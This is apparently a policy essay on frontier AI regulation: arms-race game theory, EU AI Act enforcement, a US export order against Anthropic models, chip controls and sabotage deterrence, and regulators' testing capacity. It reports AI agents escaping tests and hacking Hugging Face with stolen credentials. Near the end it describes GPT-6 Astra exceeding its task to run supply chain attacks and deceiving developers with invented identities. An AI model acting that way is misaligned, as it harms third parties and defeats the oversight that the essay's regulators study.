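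So a government deciding whether to regulate needs to know how likely it is to stay ahead afterwards. If regulation requires audits or a delay of a few weeks, the United States has a good chance of keeping a lead of several months, which favours the second model. The first model may be more accurate if regulation requires a halt lasting years.

Roussel and colleagues make the generous assumptions that a pause removes all the risk and that the race ends with the first winner, although a losing state might go on to build a dangerous system of its own. Their result also depends on how leaders see the danger, not on its actual size. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls and new government institutes as signs that leaders are taking the danger more seriously. But a president who calls it a hoax presumably thinks a catastrophe won't happen or would do little harm, so in this model he has no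 reason to pause.

### Can restraint change what the rival does?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. If both hold back, each scores 3. If both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0.

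They change two of these numbers. If both countries race, each gets only 1, because a race raises the risks of losing control of AI, preventive war and nuclear escalation. A race also makes safety tests less useful, since finding a danger helps little if nobody is willing to stop. The payoff for racing alone falls to 3, because the winner may not get a decisive advantage. A country now gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back.

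A defender of racing can use these same numbers. Against a rival that races, racing is still worth 1 and holding back 0, so racing is never the worse choice. The case against racing therefore needs further support, such as evidence that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe it does, because a country that races convinces its rival that it must race too. They mean the numbers only as a ranking, but on a literal reading, holding back is better if it reduces the rival's chance of racing by more than a third, say from 90% to below 60%.

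Nobody knows whether American restraint would have much effect on China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, a case they consider unrealistic. They also set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than a rival's victory. If extinction would be much worse, holding back could be right even against a rival that races, provided it lowered the chance of extinction enough.

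### From rivalry to no rules at all

Trump's position goes further than the argument from rivalry supports. If the trouble with regulating alone is that China wouldn't slow down, the United States has a reason to seek limits that bind both countries. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected those limits too. His position is consistent if he expects the United States to win and victory to be safe, but then it depends on whether American companies can control their own systems, which Amodei doubts.

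House Speaker Mike Johnson shares Trump's fear of losing the American lead in AI, but he still wants "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away". Rules on testing, incident reporting and security would fit that description and reduce the lead only slightly. A strict limit on training is harder to defend against the argument that a rival would catch up.

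## Can one jurisdiction's rules bind developers based elsewhere?

A government has no authority over a laboratory in another country, but it decides who may sell in its own market. If that market is valuable enough, foreign developers may obey the government's rules to keep their customers there. The European Union depends on this power over market access more than the United States or China does, because it has about 450 million fairly rich consumers and few leading AI developers of its own.

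The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way the size of the EU's market spreads its rules beyond its borders. *The Brussels Effect* (2020) distinguishes two ways this happens. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making two. Other governments may also copy EU law, often because companies that already comply want their competitors to bear the same costs. Company compliance matters more for this question because it doesn't require a foreign government's consent, but it lasts only as long as companies find it profitable.

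### Bradford's conditions

Bradford expects companies to follow one jurisdiction's rules worldwide only under five conditions. Frontier AI meets some of them much better than others.

1. The market is large. The EU's is, for anyone who sells AI services. It matters less to a developer that expects most of its gains from using its models internally, for example to speed up its own research.
2. The regulator has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules. The Commission can fine developers and restrict their models, and it has a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But it has had its enforcement powers only since August.
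3. The rules are stricter than those elsewhere. The EU's heavier duties start at a tenth of California's compute threshold and carry much larger fines.
4. Whatever the rules apply to can't easily move away. European users of AI stay where they are, so a developer that wants to sell to them gains nothing by moving its headquarters. It can still train and test its models wherever it likes.
5. The company can't cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else. Bradford calls this non-divisibility, and it is the most doubtful condition for AI.

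### What a developer can confine to Europe

Training a frontier model is so expensive that few companies would train a second one just for Europe. Rules about how a developer trains its model or guards the weights therefore tend to benefit people everywhere. Required safety tests have some of the same benefit because the results apply wherever the model is used, but nobody makes the developer act on them outside Europe.

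Safeguards are much easier to vary by jurisdiction. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both Anthropic models, are the same underlying model with different levels of protection. A developer could also give Europeans one set of filters and Americans another.

A developer can also release a model on different dates in different places. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its profits in Europe, and the tests the EU wants take three months. Waiting everywhere costs the company five times as much as waiting only in Europe, so it has a strong reason to launch elsewhere first. People outside Europe would then be using the model before the tests were finished.

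The next table compares three possible EU rules for a developer that makes $2 billion a year in Europe. All the numbers are invented.

| Rule | Yearly cost of following it worldwide | Yearly cost of following it only in Europe | Yearly cost of leaving Europe | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside safety tests | $100 million | $100 million, since the model is the same | $2 billion | Test once for everyone |
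| Stricter filters | $400 million | $50 million | $2 billion | Filters for Europeans only |
| Cap on training compute | $5 billion | $1 billion, for a second, smaller model | $2 billion | A smaller model for Europe |

A developer that applied the training cap worldwide would fall behind its competitors in every market, so it would rather build the large model and sell Europeans a small one. The EU can therefore probably get developers to follow its testing and security standards worldwide, but not a limit on the pace of development, the kind of rule that lowers the risk most in Gan's model.

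There is still little evidence that the AI Act has changed conduct outside Europe. Most of the leading American developers signed the Code of Practice, but several had published safety frameworks before the EU required them, and it's hard to know what they would have done without the Act.

### Governments that copy the law

Some governments have passed laws with features similar to the EU's. South Korea's AI Basic Act uses a compute threshold, and Colorado's 2024 law used the EU's category of "high-risk" systems. But Colorado has since replaced its law, and the EU has postponed its own high-risk rules. California's and New York's rules for frontier developers are much the same as those in the EU's Code, though such similarities may come from shared concerns rather than EU influence.

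The law professor Filippo Lancieri expects a divided world. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes governments that use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to promote their national interests, and companies that try to turn those rules to their own advantage. Where rules differ, companies can move or restructure an activity so that a laxer jurisdiction's rules apply, which is called regulatory arbitrage. If each government responds with its own demands, companies face a costly patchwork of rules. Countries with similar interests may then form clubs with common standards, but high stakes and differing interests push governments towards isolation.

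That would be neither a worldwide standard nor a Brussels effect. The result depends on governments treating AI as a contest, because a government that does so will be reluctant to let its companies follow a rival's rules. Lancieri supports the argument with the history of competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. Privacy is an awkward precedent, since EU privacy law is also one of Bradford's main examples of the Brussels effect.

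### The first enforcement steps

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). About ten developers of the most advanced models got questions about safety, and about 20 companies got questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that several Chinese companies were among the recipients (dpa-AFX, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026).

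The safety questions covered how developers use outside experts to test their models and how they monitor models after release. The Commission then sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents had broken out of tests. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told ECO and other reporters in Lisbon that the Commission sent these questions on Friday, 6 November, but Bloomberg's unnamed sources said it made the request in October.

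The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

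So far the EU has obtained only information, but that information has some value. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission on their summer incidents before making them public. California's law, by contrast, did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. The Commission could not yet fine anyone when it received these briefings, though it was about to gain that power.

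### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

The companies' most obvious defence is that the AI Act exempts research and testing. Their agents escaped during tests, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply.

A Commission official has offered a way around this, saying that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing but that they become applicable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). This is a broad reading of a law about models that companies supply to customers. It would also make the duties begin only after containment had failed, too late for a risk assessment to prevent the escape.

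Article 55 of the Act gives the Commission a better argument. It requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks from developing those models, as well as from selling them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell such models in Europe. The Commission could therefore treat the escapes as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which is how Bloomberg's sources describe the possible case. The companies would presumably answer that their duties concern the models they sell, and that the research model was a different one.

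The Act's preamble also leaves the Commission some room to regulate models that a company uses only internally. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, draws on a passage that exempts such a model if its use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that whatever they keep in-house is exempt. Agents that log in with other people's credentials and copy private code arguably affect people's rights. But in EU law a preamble only helps to interpret the articles and can't create a duty by itself.

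OpenAI and Anthropic could challenge any penalty in the EU's courts, so a final ruling may take years. If they won, the Commission would have authority over the models Europeans can buy but very little over the months before a model's release. Some agents have already escaped during that period.

### The threat of American retaliation

In July the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Webull, citing CNBC, reported that he also threatened a "substantial" tariff.

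The EU exported more than €500 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so each extra percentage point of tariff on those goods would come to over €5 billion a year. That is many times the largest AI Act fine for a developer with $20 billion in revenue. If the Commission compared only these two amounts, it would never fine an American developer.

The threat has not stopped the Commission so far. It sent its first requests for information a month later, though such requests commit it to little. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigns for enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By that estimate, the Commission has until early February.

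A European regulator might do better to order changes than to impose a fine. An order to isolate tests properly would be less provocative than fining an American company, and it would reduce the danger directly. Its effects would also be hard to confine to Europe, because a developer has no separate European test environment.

### Late releases and other ways around the rules

Developers have often released AI products late in Europe. Google released its Bard chatbot in the US and UK in March 2023 but in the EU only in July, after the Irish data protection regulator asked for more information. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until April 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act. In 2024 Meta withheld the versions of its open-weight Llama models that can process images in Europe, complaining that regulation there was unpredictable.

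None of these cases arose from the AI Act's duties for frontier models, and most of the delays lasted only months. But they show that companies can launch a product elsewhere without waiting until they can launch it in Europe.

A limited release can leave Europe without access to a model even when no European rule is involved. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes how Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and EU bodies still had no access to it in May 2026. At the time, OpenAI was discussing access to its own model with the Commission. Lack of access protects Europeans from some domestic misuse of a model, but it also prevents them from using the model to find flaws in their own systems. It doesn't prevent an agent that escapes from a test in California from reaching their servers.

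A developer can avoid EU rules on its strongest model without relocating. It can keep that model in-house, use it to build better ones, and sell Europeans only weaker models that meet every EU rule. This is the most worrying form of avoidance, and it becomes more attractive as AI does more of AI research.

Developers of open-weight models can also exclude the EU through their licences. In 2024, Meta denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use its image-processing models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that builds such a model into a product for the EU counts as the model's provider and takes on the provider's duties. This partly makes up for the original developer's absence, but it may leave a small European company responsible for a model that it did not train and can't properly test. Neither the licence nor the guidelines will deter criminals who download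 the weights.

The EU has the least power over a foreign laboratory that publishes its model weights and has no office, customers or bank account in Europe. The guidelines treat a public download as a way of placing a model on the EU market, so the Act may legally apply. But the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine, and if it made hosting sites remove the files, copies would remain elsewhere. A company such as Alibaba, which sells cloud services in Europe, has more to lose. The Chinese companies' answers to the August requests should give some idea of how much they value the European market.

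### The American order of June 2026

A developer's home government can act more directly than a foreign one, as the United States did in June. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. On 12 June, it received an order to cut off access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). An American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A law firm's note, Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

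Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. This is an example of Bradford's non-divisibility under an American rule, since the company couldn't restrict some users without restricting all of them. If the order had depended on users' location instead, Anthropic could probably have kept serving people in the United States.

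The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. If so, the order did very little to reduce the danger. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it says government testers at CAISI also judged the safeguards extremely strong before and after the changes Anthropic made in response.

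On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Europeans got the stricter filter too, although no European official had taken part in the decision. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models, and staff and computing power to test them.

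Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 because the US government compelled it to. Dario Amodei had earlier resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The US order took effect the day it arrived, whereas the EU has spent more than three months questioning the company without opening a formal case. However, the EU has to follow a procedure that companies can contest. Anthropic complained that the US order lacked such a procedure. It agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

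The order controlled access to two finished models but did not prohibit Anthropic from training the next one. A home government can also use this power for reasons other than safety. European companies that relied on Fable 5 lost access overnight because of a foreign government's decision, which helps explain why Virkkunen wants Europe to build its own foundation models. If those models reached the frontier, the EU would have the same direct authority over their developers, but the race would have another competitor.

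The US government could do this because Anthropic is an American company based in San Francisco. The government has no such authority over Moonshot or DeepSeek, and any influence it has on how fast they advance comes mainly from the American chips they want to buy.

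## Can chip controls or deterrence take the place of an agreement?

A government that can't regulate a foreign laboratory can still try to slow it down by cutting off its supply of chips, or deter it from the most dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them. Neither approach requires the rival's consent. The United States has restricted chip sales to China since 2022, so there is some evidence of how well chip controls work, but the case for threatening sabotage is almost entirely theoretical.

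### Why chips are a chokepoint

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. The high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors comes mainly from South Korea. These companies all depend on American technology, which gives the US government a legal basis for restricting what they sell. The government can therefore keep China from buying the best chips and the tools to make its own.

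Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

### What the American rules allow

Nvidia's H200 is the most powerful chip that American companies can realistically hope to sell to China, though it is less advanced than Nvidia's current products. Until January 2026, the Commerce Department's default was to refuse licences to export it there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review. The exporter has to show that no American customer will wait longer as a result, and total shipments of the chip to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received.

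Large sales could still matter a great deal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until at least 2028. But Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that, as of June, Chinese authorities had not let the country's AI companies buy the chips that Washington had approved. Beijing wants them to use Chinese chips, and its policy currently limits H200 sales more than American law does.

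Renting chips was a better alternative for Chinese companies. American rules stopped them from buying the best chips, but most lawyers read the rules as allowing them to use the same chips in someone else's data centre. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described more than $21 billion of investment in data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, much of it to serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years.

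On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, which took effect three days later. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power. The limit is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. Suppliers must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them, and a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). To make smuggling harder, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Some data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

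### Ways around the controls

The new rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. That exemption could be large, because the operator of the two biggest sites in Johor, Malaysia, gets 69% of its revenue from a company with a short-video platform, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

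The rule may not survive in court either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department used to advise companies that providing computing power as a service fell outside export law, and that it had supported a bill to give it authority over such services. According to National Law Review's somewhat skeptical *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the department now maintains that its rules have prohibited providing these services to Chinese companies since 2023.

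Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Some of these chips may have come through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track its chips' locations, which should make smuggling harder.

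A laboratory with few chips can also use them better. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways to do this: inventing more efficient methods, replicating the leaders' methods, and training on the output of the leaders' models. Chip controls do little to prevent any of these, though a company that has trained its own model on an American model's output still needs chips to serve that model to customers.

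China's own chips are the most important way around the controls in the long run, but they are far from replacing Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer, to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Each Huawei chip is also much weaker, so Huawei's total output would come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

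The bank UBS thinks Chinese companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors by 2028, up from 40% last year (Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*). This is consistent with Epoch AI's forecast, since a country can make nearly all the chips it uses and still have far too few.

### The effect on Chinese compute and models

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up a fifth of China's compute, but a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. For every ten percentage points of this rented compute that the rule stops, China's compute for frontier training would fall a little more than a month further behind by the end of 2028. A six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would require the rule to stop about half of the rented compute. The delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter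 than the delay in compute, because Chinese companies can still copy.

Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that shortages of computing power had contributed to repeated slowdowns in their research over the past year, according to the Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but one source told Reuters that the new rule could delay it until 2027. If Moonshot lost all of its overseas compute, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year, according to a person familiar with the company cited in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

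This evidence is limited. Chinese models were only about six months behind American ones in the autumn, despite four years of controls and an American advantage of roughly 16 to one in compute. American companies have since cracked down on distillation, so if the gap widens next year, it will be hard to tell how much of the change is due to chips. DeepSeek is training its next flagship model on Huawei's chips, and that model's performance will be better evidence of how much China still needs Nvidia's chips.

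### How much room this gives a regulator

Chip controls slow the rival's own research, so the rival would take longer to catch up if the leader paused. Gan calculated the effect of several such changes. The last column assumes that the leader pauses for as long as it can without being overtaken, and that the danger ends when the first country completes the takeoff period.

| Change to the rival | Catch-up time | Worldwide risk after the longest pause |
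|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 29% |
| Its research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months | 24% |
| Its own research is 25% slower | 13.5 months | 24% |
| It copies half as fast | 14.9 months | 18% |

These gains are fairly small, and the November rule would probably produce a smaller gain at first. In Gan's model, the speed of research depends on the square root of compute. If the rule removed all of the rented compute, a third of what China can use for frontier training, China's own research would slow by about 18%, and its catch-up time would rise from 12 months to roughly 13. The effect would grow if the rule also stopped China from renting more chips in later years.

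In this example, slowing the rival's research by 10% adds about 0.6 months, and so does slowing its copying by 10%. So a government that wants more time could gain as much by making its own companies protect their models as by policing data centres in Malaysia. Gan doesn't estimate which would be cheaper, but better security at home needs no cooperation from Malaysia.

The Institute for Progress, the think tank behind the 16-to-one estimate, wants tighter controls to give the United States more time to manage the risks of automated AI research. If the government uses that time to race instead, the controls will only have widened the US lead.

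### A separate Chinese supply chain

Controls also give Chinese chipmakers more customers. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, said that the rule would slow innovation at Chinese AI companies but was "great news" for Chinese chip manufacturers, which now have the whole home market (Pak (2026), in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long argued that the United States would do better to keep China dependent on American technology.

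That argument was stronger before Beijing turned down Nvidia's H200. China's government has evidently decided to build its own chip supply whatever Washington does, since it won't let its companies buy better foreign chips. Controls may still speed this up by forcing Chinese companies that would rather buy from Nvidia to use domestic chips. As China becomes self-sufficient, the United States loses this source of pressure, and it becomes harder to use chip sales to verify compliance with an agreement.

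The damage to trust is harder to measure. China's Ministry of Commerce called the November rule an abuse of export controls. China has also been building its own controls. In October it proposed adding 40 technologies, many related to AI, to its list of restricted exports, and immediately began requiring companies to register such exports, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

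But the controls haven't stopped the two governments from talking. By the time the rule came out, they had agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump still went to Shenzhen that week. China can accept a warning system while the United States restricts its access to chips, because it gives up almost nothing by doing so. It would give up far more by accepting a limit on training that preserved the American lead, and a Chinese official could reasonably see the chip controls as evidence that the limit was meant to preserve that lead.

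### Deterrence by sabotage

A larger American lead might also be dangerous in itself. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that great powers won't accept being far behind in AI. They say a superintelligence would threaten other states whether or not the country that built it could control it, so those states would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

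"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks on a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Since every government can foresee this, none should expect an all-out bid for dominance to succeed. The paper argues that an American crash programme to build superintelligence would typically lead to extreme escalation.

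In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to punish an attack after it happens, but under MAIM it threatens to stop a rival's project before it is finished, which is harder. Let q be the chance that the rival's project ends in disaster for the threatening state, L the loss if it does, s the chance that sabotage prevents the disaster, and C the expected loss from retaliation. Sabotage is worthwhile only if q × s × L is greater than C.

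As an invented example, if q is 30%, s is 50% and L is 100, the state would accept an expected loss from retaliation of up to 15. If the rival improves its security until sabotage has only a 10% chance of working, that figure falls to 3, and the rival may reasonably conclude that the threat is a bluff.

### Would the threat work?

The threatening state has to notice the project in time. Large data centres are hard to hide, and Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Huawei's big site in Inner Mongolia from outside the company. But two separate estimates of China's total compute in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in April, and ChinaTalk was confident of that only to within a factor of ten. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but they would still have to learn what the chips were being used for, possibly within a few months if progress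 sped up as it does in Gan's model.

MAIM could plausibly work without certainty, because a government might sabotage a project it merely suspects, and fear of this would deter its rival. But a state that acts on suspicion will sometimes attack a harmless project. It might also blame a rival for an accident, since a government whose data centre failed during a crisis could be as unsure of the culprit as Hugging Face was in July.

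Both sides also need to know what would provoke an attack. AI takes over AI research gradually, so no single event marks the red line as clearly as a nuclear explosion would. If the line were the use of AI to build better AI, American companies would already have crossed it. Governments could choose and announce a more measurable line, such as a maximum amount of compute for automated research. But a line works best if the rival accepts it and can show that it is complying, and two governments that had arranged this would already have negotiated much of an agreement.

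The most serious objection to deterrence is the danger of war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missiles would be the only way left to stop them, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Security standards that protect a model's weights from theft would also make sabotage harder. Attackers might still be able to cut a data centre's power without getting into its computers, which would leave an option between a cyberattack on the laboratory and a missile strike. But some of China's compute is in Malaysia, so even limited sabotage could draw in a country that isn't part of the contest.

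Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum nevertheless consider deterrence promising, especially if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive victory was close. Unlike chip controls, deterrence slows both sides. They doubt that it could stop AI progress permanently. More efficient training supports that doubt, because a project that needs fewer chips is easier to hide and rebuild.

### Safety inside the rival's laboratories

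Chip controls can give the leading country a few extra months, and fear of sabotage may make governments more cautious about an open bid for dominance. Neither makes a foreign laboratory test its models or isolate its agents properly, and either could make it less careful.

Chip controls could lead smaller Chinese developers to cut safety tests, which use computing power and bring in no revenue, although there is no evidence yet that the controls have had this effect. Developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek don't make a profit and must keep releasing new models to raise money, according to Hindustan Times. With fewer chips, they have to give something up. DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot since mid-November to free computing power for training, according to people familiar with the matter.

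A laboratory threatened with sabotage has reason to hide its most advanced work and its accidents, because reporting an escaped model would also reveal how capable the model was. This secrecy would make the new warning channel less useful when it was most needed.

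## Can regulators find out what frontier systems do?

A developer that hides an accident from a rival country may hide it from its own government too. To learn what frontier systems do, a regulator needs skilled staff, access to models before and after release, tests with meaningful results, and prompt reports of incidents. The European Union has strong legal powers but a small technical team. Britain has more testers but can't make a company hand over a model. The American testing centre has little money or influence.

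### Staff and budgets

The EU's AI Office has more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a parliamentary answer by Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. In July, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but the numbers are close enough that AP may have been describing the same unit.

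The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The official who took over in January has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

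Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff, and some of its leaders used to run teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

Congress gives the American centre, CAISI, $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. A government loan raises CAISI's funds to about $15 million this year, but it has less than a third of AISI's staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre has talent, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI, but its leadership is unstable. In April the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days.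 His successor resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now acting director. The government has also renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

It is much harder to tell how many people China's Cyberspace Administration has for this work.

The companies have far more money than regulators. Developing one leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, more than AISI's annual budget. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, or about $48 million a day, and Congress's annual grant to CAISI would cover about five hours of that. A regulator doesn't need to match this spending, because testing a model costs much less than building one. Hiring is probably the harder problem, because the companies also want to employ the people who can test frontier models.

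### Access to the models

The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and interview company staff, and it has a confidential tool for whistleblowers. That tool could be important in a case like the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI's on-call team saw no need to stop the test after the June alarm, because an employee who disagreed could now report the team's decision.

AISI depends on voluntary agreements, which proved fragile in September. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September. The White House then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers the models they launched on 22 September until American officials had examined them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

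In October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

Nobody has to act on what CAISI finds. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's models days before the government forced them offline in June, but that its results had little influence on the decision. The same month, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. In *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let publication resume, pointing out that CAISI had warned businesses about security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. In November, ABC News reported that CAISI's officials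 had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could then alter or mute CAISI's findings, though others think the arrangement could bring CAISI more prominence and money.

Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that wouldn't show how a finished agent behaves with a computer and an internet connection.

### What a test can and can't show

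AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra show what government testing can find. AISI ran the tests in a simulation, with the model's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model went outside the scope of its task and carried out a supply chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. The figure was 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. GPT-6 Astra also invented identities to deceive software developers. After AISI rewrote the instructions to specify which systems the model could attack, it still sometimes attacked others, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

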